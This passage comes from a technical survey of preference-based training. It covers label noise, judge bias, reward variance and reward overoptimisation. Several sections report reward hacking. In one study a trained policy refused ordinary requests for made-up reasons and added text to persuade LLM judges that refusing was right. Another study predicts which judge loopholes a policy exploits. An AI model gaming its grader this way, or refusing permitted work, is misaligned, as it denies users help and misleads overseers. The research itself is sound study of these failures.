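which is 1.39 for an error rate of 20% and 0.41 for 40%. A policy seldom sees the same pair with both labels, so in practice this averaging happens across similar pairs.

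Random errors also shrink the margin when people's preferences are less certain. If people prefer a response with probability 0.8, a discriminator with 20% random errors picks it with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and the best margin drops from 1.39 to 0.75. The margin keeps its sign as long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, so the policy still learns the right preference, but more weakly.

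Label errors also slow training. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half in the DPO gradient. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, those labels push the policy the wrong way and the remaining $1-e$ push it the right way, so the average push is $1-2e$ times as strong as it would be without errors. At an error rate of 20% it has 60% of that strength, and at 40% it has 20%.

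Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out what this costs in data. They assume that the developer knows the error rate and uses a corrected loss,

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2e},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)$ is the DPO loss with the labels as given and $\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)$ is the loss with them swapped. On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given. For a simple class of policies, the bound on the error in the learned policy grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, and matching the result of clean labels takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs:

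| Label accuracy | Growth in error bound | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 5 | 25 |

By this formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 65% cuts the number of pairs needed by more than half, while raising it from 90% to 95% cuts the number by only about a fifth. A few points of accuracy therefore help most when the discriminator is poor.

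Experiments in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) show the same pattern. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting point with 45% of labels wrong, but completely random labels made it worse. This helps explain why the roughly 10% of wrong labels barely harmed the ConsistRM judge.

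Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs and trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave the policy's reviews an average score of 0.99 after DPO on clean labels, 0.88 after DPO on the noisy ones, and 0.99 with the corrected loss. The drop was larger for PPO, from 0.99 with a reward model trained on clean labels to 0.78 with one trained on noisy labels.

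Noise in the gold labels also has a fairly small effect on an explicit reward model trained on them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. A reward model can thus be more accurate than its training labels if the errors in those labels are random.

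### Systematic errors redirect the policy

Real discriminators usually make mistakes that follow a pattern. *DeDPO* used labels from a vision-language model that agreed with people on 80% of image pairs, and compared them with human labels after flipping 20% of those at random. The two sets were equally accurate, but *DeDPO* found recurring biases in the model's disagreements with people.

Suppose length is unrelated to quality, so the longer response is better in half of all pairs. A discriminator labels every pair correctly when the longer response is better, but mislabels 40% of the pairs when the shorter one is better. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a discriminator that mislabels a random 20% of pairs. But it labels the longer response as better in 70% of all pairs, compared with 50% under random errors, so the policy can lower its loss by writing longer responses. Training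 on more pairs from this discriminator would reinforce the bias toward length, whereas more pairs with random errors would help the policy learn which responses are better.

Some consistent errors are harmless, such as rating every response one point too high. Reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* stayed about as accurate when all the training ratings shifted this way. Errors are dangerous when they depend on a property the policy can change.

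Corrections for random noise can fail when label errors are systematic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) points out that the usual noise-robust versions of DPO apply the same correction to every pair. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a method that models random noise did worse than plain DPO when at least 20% of the labels were wrong in a way that favoured short responses.

Clean labels can help offset a discriminator's errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several noise-robust methods in simulations, after tuning each one on clean validation data. The corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO* trailed the best method by 0.026 in relative error under random flips and by 0.030 under flips that depended on the responses' features, so the gap was only slightly larger when the errors were patterned. *DeDPO* likewise stresses that correcting a judge's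 bias requires information about people's true preferences.

### The choice of pairs can expose a judge's bias

Even a judge whose biases cancel out on one dataset can mislead training on another. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study this for developers who use some human labels and a larger number of judge labels to fit a reward function. For a pair $z$, let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability that the first response is better minus the probability that people would prefer it. Let $X(z)$ be the difference between the two responses in some feature, such as length. The quantity that matters is the average

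$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(z)\,X(z)\big].$$

If $b$ is zero, the judge's errors don't bias the fitted reward towards or away from that feature. If $b$ is nonzero, treating the judge's labels as human labels can move the reward away from what people want.

Suppose a judge overstates the longer response's chances by 0.1 in conversations and understates them by 0.1 in coding tasks. If $X(z) = 1$ whenever the first response is longer by a standard amount, and there are equal numbers of both kinds of task, $b$ is zero. If a developer's selection method picks conversations 80% of the time, the same judge gives $b = 0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, and the fitted reward starts to favour length. A check on the original mixture would not have detected this bias.

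Du and colleagues tested ways of choosing pairs on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and labels from 17 LLM judges. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the policy implied by the fitted reward is than the policy implied by a reward fitted to a separate set of human preferences. Lower is better:

| How pairs for the judge are chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with people (%) |
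|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82 |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| Most informative pairs, ignoring the judge's bias in the choice | 2.81 | 58.21 |
| Most informative pairs, allowing for the judge's bias | 1.99 | 58.27 |

The last three methods agree with people almost equally often, but regret after random selection is about two and a half times as high as with the best method. Choosing the most uncertain pairs made the fitted reward worse than it was with no new labels. These results show that similarly accurate methods can lead to very different regret. They don't show how large the differences would be in practice, because the policies were calculated over fixed sets of responses and no language models were trained.

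### Reward variance

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a discriminator scores two responses. This matters for *policy gradient* methods such as PPO, which use the scores themselves. They make responses with above-average scores more probable, and the further a score is above the average, the larger the update.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the *reward variance*. For a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$, it is

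$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. The variance is low if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it separates unlikely ones widely.

They prove that if $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the average gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

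$$V^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. Low variance makes the gradient small and, as the proof shows, keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance.

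Accuracy does not prevent low variance. In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. For any starting policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the policy improve arbitrarily slowly, and a second reward model that makes it improve quickly despite ranking almost every pair wrongly.

The inaccurate model works by giving one good response a much higher score than all the others. The policy moves towards that response even if the model ranks the rest in the wrong order. With 100 possible responses, such a model can rank as few as 2% of pairs correctly. This is an extreme construction, but the general version of the theorem shows that at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly.

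### Two discriminators with the same ranking

Variance depends on the units of the scores, since doubling every score quadruples it. A fair comparison therefore has to put the discriminators on a common scale first. In this example, A is the best response and C the worst, and both discriminators rank them correctly. The normalised scores run from −1 for the worst response to 1 for the best:

| Response | Probability under the policy | Discriminator 1, raw | Discriminator 2, raw | Discriminator 1, normalised | Discriminator 2, normalised |
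|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 20 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The reward variance is 0.82 for the first discriminator and 0.08 for the second. The second uses nearly its whole scale to separate C from A and B, but the policy rarely produces C. It barely distinguishes A from B, the two responses the policy usually produces.

For the simplified policy, one step of policy gradient changes each response's adjustable number in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With the first discriminator, A's number rises relative to B's at a rate of $0.49 \times 1.8 = 0.88$, and with the second, at $0.49 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Both discriminators rank A and B correctly, but the policy learns to prefer A about 18 times as fast with the first.

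If the policy wrote C more often, the second discriminator would have higher variance. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, as Razin and colleagues prove in a third theorem.

### Variance and accuracy in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on data with different shares of on-policy pairs, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold source. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. Each then guided a Pythia policy with 2.8B parameters through RLOO, a policy gradient method cheaper than PPO. Off-policy accuracy in this table refers to UltraFeedback responses, which came from other models:

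| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Off-policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Even the unaltered gold reward was a slower teacher at first than one of the imperfect models, though in longer runs the imperfect models stopped improving sooner and sometimes made the policy worse. These are the correlations with the increase in gold reward after one pass over the prompts:

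| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On-policy accuracy may still be useful. The correlations cover only six reward models, and the squeezed one has a large influence on them. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which of the two matters. The squeezed model can, but only because its scores are uninformative by design.

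The off-policy accuracy result is more useful to a developer. Of the five reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate on other models' responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

They also tried four publicly available reward models on several policies, and the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce a higher gold reward. Higher variance helps a policy raise the reward model's score faster, but whether the gold reward also rises depends on the reward model's accuracy.

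### Some errors are harmless or even useful

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examines which errors do damage. It shows that policy gradient can get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a gold score of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others score −1. The average score is −0.44, so the initial push is $0.3 \times 1.24 = 0.37$ for the mediocre response and $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$ for the best. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly every time and rarely samples the best one.

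A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this problem. The best response is then the only one that scores above average, so training moves the policy directly toward it. Some other errors make no difference, such as misranking two responses that both score below the policy's average, because training makes neither more probable.

Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train four policies with 1B to 3B parameters. Ordinary accuracy only weakly predicted which reward model would raise the gold score most. A version of accuracy that does not penalize mistakes about below-average responses was usually a better predictor, but the correlations still stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one used no artificially compressed scores, so it is stronger evidence that accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a reward model for policy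 gradient training.

### What changes with DPO

These theorems concern policy gradient and don't carry over to DPO with binary labels. Both discriminators in the three-response example would pick the same response in every pair, so DPO would make identical updates with either. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores are very close together would work poorly with RLOO but would be an ideal labeller for DPO on any given set of pairs.

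Score gaps still matter if the developer uses them to choose the pairs. A wide gap makes it less likely that a small scoring error has reversed the label. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained policies on three sets of 5,000 pairs with different gaps between the judge's scores. On SysBench, a test of following system instructions, the policies satisfied 83.2% of the constraints after training on gaps of at least 3 points, 82.9% after gaps of 2, and 80.9% after gaps of 1. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that image generators also learned faster and ended up better with the widest gaps than with the narrowest.

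The best policy can come from preference pairs with less than the widest possible score gap. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) got its best policies by pairing a high-scoring response with one about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring one. Pairs with small gaps improved the policy little, but no pairing made it worse than it was at the start.

There is also a case for choosing pairs that are hard for the policy. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) got better results by selecting pairs with a small gap in implicit reward than by selecting pairs with a large margin. The two findings are compatible if the gaps come from different models. A large gap in an outside discriminator's scores suggests that the label is right, and a small gap in implicit reward suggests that the policy can still learn from the pair. Theory gives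 less support to this combination, since *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves faster convergence for pairs on which the scores and the policy's probabilities both differ widely and in the same direction.

Developers can also use the score gaps in the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's scores instead of its binary labels. This did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. With such a loss, the size of the scores affects the policy again, and so do errors in their size.

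### When a high benchmark score doesn't carry over

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared reward models in two uses. The first was *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without any training. On most of the benchmark's questions, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives about 25%. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per question for best-of-N, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. A strong correlation makes sense here because best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

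The second use was PPO. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. The table gives the range for each group:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
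| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu base, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

Accuracy matters a great deal in the second row. The worst reward model scored 6.1 on the benchmark and had learned to score bad responses above good ones. PPO with this model lowered the policy's score to 38.0. A reward model that scored 21.9, close to guessing, left the policy's score almost unchanged at 54.2, and one that scored 42.0 raised it to 56.4.

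Above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50, more accurate reward models did not produce visibly better policies. The nine reward models in the first row span 19 points on that benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO span only 1.2 points, and the best policy came from the second-least accurate reward model. However, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so these scores could hide differences in how soon a policy starts to deteriorate.

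The reward models in the third row, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but they produced worse policies than every reward model in the first row. The most accurate one, at 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Differences in training data can't fully explain this, because one of the three was trained on the same preference data as most of the first row and still reached only 56.4. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models trained on other prompts also lagged, though by less.

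It isn't clear why the base model matters so much. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so the two kinds of reward model are fairly closely related. The Llama-based ones might distinguish poorly between the Tulu policy's responses, or rank them less accurately than the benchmark's responses, which come from many models. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which could steer a policy towards a style that doesn't help it on the tests.

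DPO uses only the ranking, like best-of-N, but it trains the policy, like PPO, so either result could be the better guide to DPO. A DPO labeller clearly doesn't need to share the policy's base model, since GPT-4o's labels worked well for Tulu 3. The Skywork reward model that labelled badly in ActiveUltraFeedback also had a Llama base. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

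## What happens when the policy is trained for long against one discriminator?

A policy trained against a fixed discriminator usually improves at first by any standard. If training continues, the discriminator's scores keep rising while the gold judge's scores level off and then fall. This happens because the policy has learned to write responses that the discriminator overrates, which is known as reward hacking. The discriminator's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of reward hacking, and a policy can even learn to write responses that the gold judge also overrates. Retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest responses reduces the damage, as long as the new labels are reliable.

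### The gold-judge experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward hacking without paying people to score thousands of responses. They used a 6B-parameter reward model as the gold standard, labelled 100,000 pairs with it, and trained smaller reward models (3M to 3B parameters) on those labels. They then trained a 1.2B policy with PPO against each small model and scored its responses with the 6B model, without using those scores to train the policy.

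The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the change in gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the climb slows and reverses. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 and returns to its starting value at about 400.

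Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference pairs also helped, but making four passes over the same pairs instead of one did not. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a 6B policy as for the 1.2B policy, so the larger policy was no more prone to reward hacking.

The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the score at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

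Random errors in the scores can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a response's score $s$ is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Its expected quality is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If noise and quality vary equally, half of any rise in the reward model's score reflects a real improvement in quality. The gold score then grows more slowly than the reward model's score, but it never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop they observed mainly to distribution shift.

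DPO produces the same curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The number of labels limits how far it is worth pushing a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified setting where the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise average quality by more than

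$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit but still risks reward hacking. The logarithm also means that extra labels bring quickly diminishing returns. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the labels by only 38%. The predicted pattern closely matched experiments with a 70B gold model and reward models of 0.6B to 4B parameters. It describes a single dataset of comparisons, not fresh labels for a policy whose responses keep changing.

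### LLM judges in long training runs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-judge experiment with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7B to 14B parameters.

The *non-reasoning* judges learned to output a mark immediately. The *reasoning* judges, with up to 8B parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and marks (*distillation*). They then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly reduced badly formatted output.

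Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). This policy gradient method samples a group of responses to each prompt, eight in this case, and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the response's *advantage*, which replaces the raw score in the update. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 prompts they had not trained on.

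All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most of them eventually got the top mark from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and led to a higher peak gold score, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge, and none helped. Giving the judge *rubrics*, lists of marking criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt, didn't help either.

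The 4B and 8B reasoning judges gave a very different result, with gold scores that kept rising throughout training. The table compares the main judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 100 when two judges always agree, calculated on 738 examples:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
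| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, short explanations | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium explanations | 86.0 | Less reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, long explanations | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning, long explanations | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted the final gold scores of policies trained against it. The non-reasoning 14B judge had higher agreement than the reasoning 4B judge (87.8 against 85.9), yet its policies ended with far lower gold scores. Three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes.

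The agreement test used responses from other models, so it probably missed the unusual responses that a policy learns to write after hundreds of steps of training against a particular judge. A short training run could also have been misleading, because with the reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose quickly.

### High gold scores for bad responses

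The policy achieved that sudden rise by misleading the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests for made-up reasons, then added text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. The gold judge gave these responses high marks. Its instructions already required it to mark down responses written to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen those instructions failed.

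The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses in pairs on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts.

If reward hacking means that the discriminator score rises while the gold score falls, the policies trained with these reasoning judges didn't do it. This example shows that the definition is weak when the gold scores come from a model. The study gives good evidence that training with distilled reasoning judges leads to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but not that it leads to better responses.

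Distillation may even have helped the policy to fool the gold judge. Exploiting a flaw found only in the small judge will lower the policy's score from the gold judge, but exploiting a flaw that the two share raises both scores. The small judges learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning and may have copied its flaws too. The results without distillation fit this explanation, because policies trained against those judges scored high with them but not with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly. Similar responses also worked on GPT-4.1, which suggests that the flaw is common among LLM judges, so a small judge might also acquire it in other ways.

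These runs trained on scores, whereas DPO uses only the order of two responses. A further experiment came closer to DPO by using 8B judges that compared responses in pairs, and it rewarded each response by the share of its group that it beat. The non-reasoning judge picked the same winner as the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge did so 94.8% of the time. As before, training with the non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking, and training with the reasoning judge led to deceptive responses with high gold scores. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% for creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2 and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Restricting the judge to comparisons therefore doesn't prevent these problems, and it made training about six times as slow.

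### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

LLM judges have many flaws, and a policy may never exploit most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges decided whether an answer to a maths problem matched a reference answer. Earlier research had identified 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct.

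GRPO can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a flaw's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}),$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, 256 in their runs. Suppose the policy produces one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. Its exposure is about 3.1. Another kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the policy produces only 0.3% of the time, has an exposure of 0.7. The first should take hold sooner, although the second is the more serious flaw in the judge.

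The main experiment consisted of 36 runs with seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of them, and the flaw with the highest exposure always came first. The table also gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen exploited flaw above an unexploited one, for 24 of the runs. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Predictor | AUROC | First exploited flaw ranked top |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
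| How often the judge accepts it | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| How often the policy produces it | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| The judge's accuracy in static tests | 0.379 | Not applicable |

The comparison with static accuracy is somewhat unfair, because each judge has a single accuracy score for all 14 flaws, which can't be used to predict which flaw a policy will exploit. Still, an AUROC below 0.5 means that exploitation was, if anything, more common with the more accurate judges. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was vulnerable in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with an accuracy of 0.933, was vulnerable in only one. The AUROC figures come from only four judges, so this pattern is better treated as a warning than as a general rule.

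Exposure also helps predict when exploitation takes hold. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before that point. It is less useful for predicting what happens later, because a flaw that the judge accepts more often can replace the one the policy exploited first.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, an accepted answer has the advantage

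$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, so one accepted trick had more than two and a half times the effect on hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could explain part of the difference.

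Blocking a single flaw delayed exploitation only slightly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block the flaw the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different one instead, just 10 or 20 steps later than before.

This evidence comes from one 1.5B policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. The untrained policy produced the worthless answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data. In the main runs these answers made up about a quarter of that data, though the predictions also held in six runs where they made up less than 4%. The method also requires a list of flaws to check, and a developer would probably not have thought to list the elaborate refusals that appeared in the experiments with reasoning judges.

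### What retraining the discriminator gains

Since a policy moves on from one blocked flaw to the next, a broader remedy is to keep retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest responses, as D2PO does with its gold labels. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and every round works as well as the first, the gold score rises by

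$$k\,R(d/k) = R(d) + \beta d \log k.$$

By this estimate, four rounds that each stop at the peak would raise the gold score four times as much as one round would. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to become inaccurate for large $k$, and later experiments showed diminishing returns after only a few rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410M policy, reward models of 70M and 160M parameters, and a 7B gold model. In each round, the current policy generated new response pairs for 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, and a new reward model supplied the reward for 6,000 steps of PPO. The first round ended in severe reward hacking, with gold scores below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score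 even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth.

The experiment also separates the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number of pairs, so newer labels help by themselves. Training on all the pairs collected so far did better still. Mixing old and new pairs without increasing the total was only slightly better than using the latest pairs alone, so most of the extra benefit of using all the pairs seems to come from the amount of data.

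In experiments with very small models, Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart each round from the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round tended not to recover once they had learned to exploit a reward model, even after a better one replaced it. This is a good reason to update the discriminator before reward hacking begins. However, restarting discards what the policy has learned, and training on all the pairs takes more compute every round.

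Updates can be much more frequent if a program can supply the labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on maths problems and updated the reward model at every step. A rule-based checker picked a correct solution from the policy's responses, another language model altered it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model trained on the pair. In a preliminary test, the checker recognised only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, which made it a reliable source of good examples.

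These are the average scores of Llama-3.2-1B on five maths benchmarks, in percent:

| Source of reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 42.2 |
| Reward model updated at every step | 42.7 |

Updating the reward model turned a large loss into a gain. When the other policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained against the fixed reward model, its rewards jumped to nearly the maximum around step 120 and its test accuracy collapsed. With the updated reward model, its rewards stayed near 0.5. The reward model's own accuracy, measured on the same test throughout, stayed close to 89.7% during the updates, compared with 89.4% before them. The updates evidently corrected mistakes on the policy's responses that this test didn't contain.

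The method improved on the checker alone by only half a point, even though it needs a second language model and extra computation. Hong and colleagues also point out that it depends on a checker, which most chat tasks lack.

### Updating without gold labels

Some recent methods adapt the discriminator to the policy without a gold source. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for creative writing and roleplay with scores from a 27B Qwen model. Every five steps, a language model looks for faults in recent scores and proposes changes to the criteria or to how the system combines them. The system rescores the same recent responses with each proposed version and adopts a version only if that version fixes the fault and preserves useful scores elsewhere.

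The faults include reward hacking and low reward variance. The method raised quality scores by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay, and Li and colleagues report less reward hacking than with fixed scoring. Other LLM judges gave the quality scores, so a flaw common to such judges could affect the results.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and updates a separate model that writes the judge's rubrics. The method pauses policy training when the scores stop distinguishing between responses, and resumes it when the new rubrics stop improving. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge trains alongside the policy. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, mainly through better labels on difficult pairs. Adapting to the policy therefore didn't make the judge worse in general, though a fixed benchmark can't rule out new flaws in how it judges the policy's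 responses.

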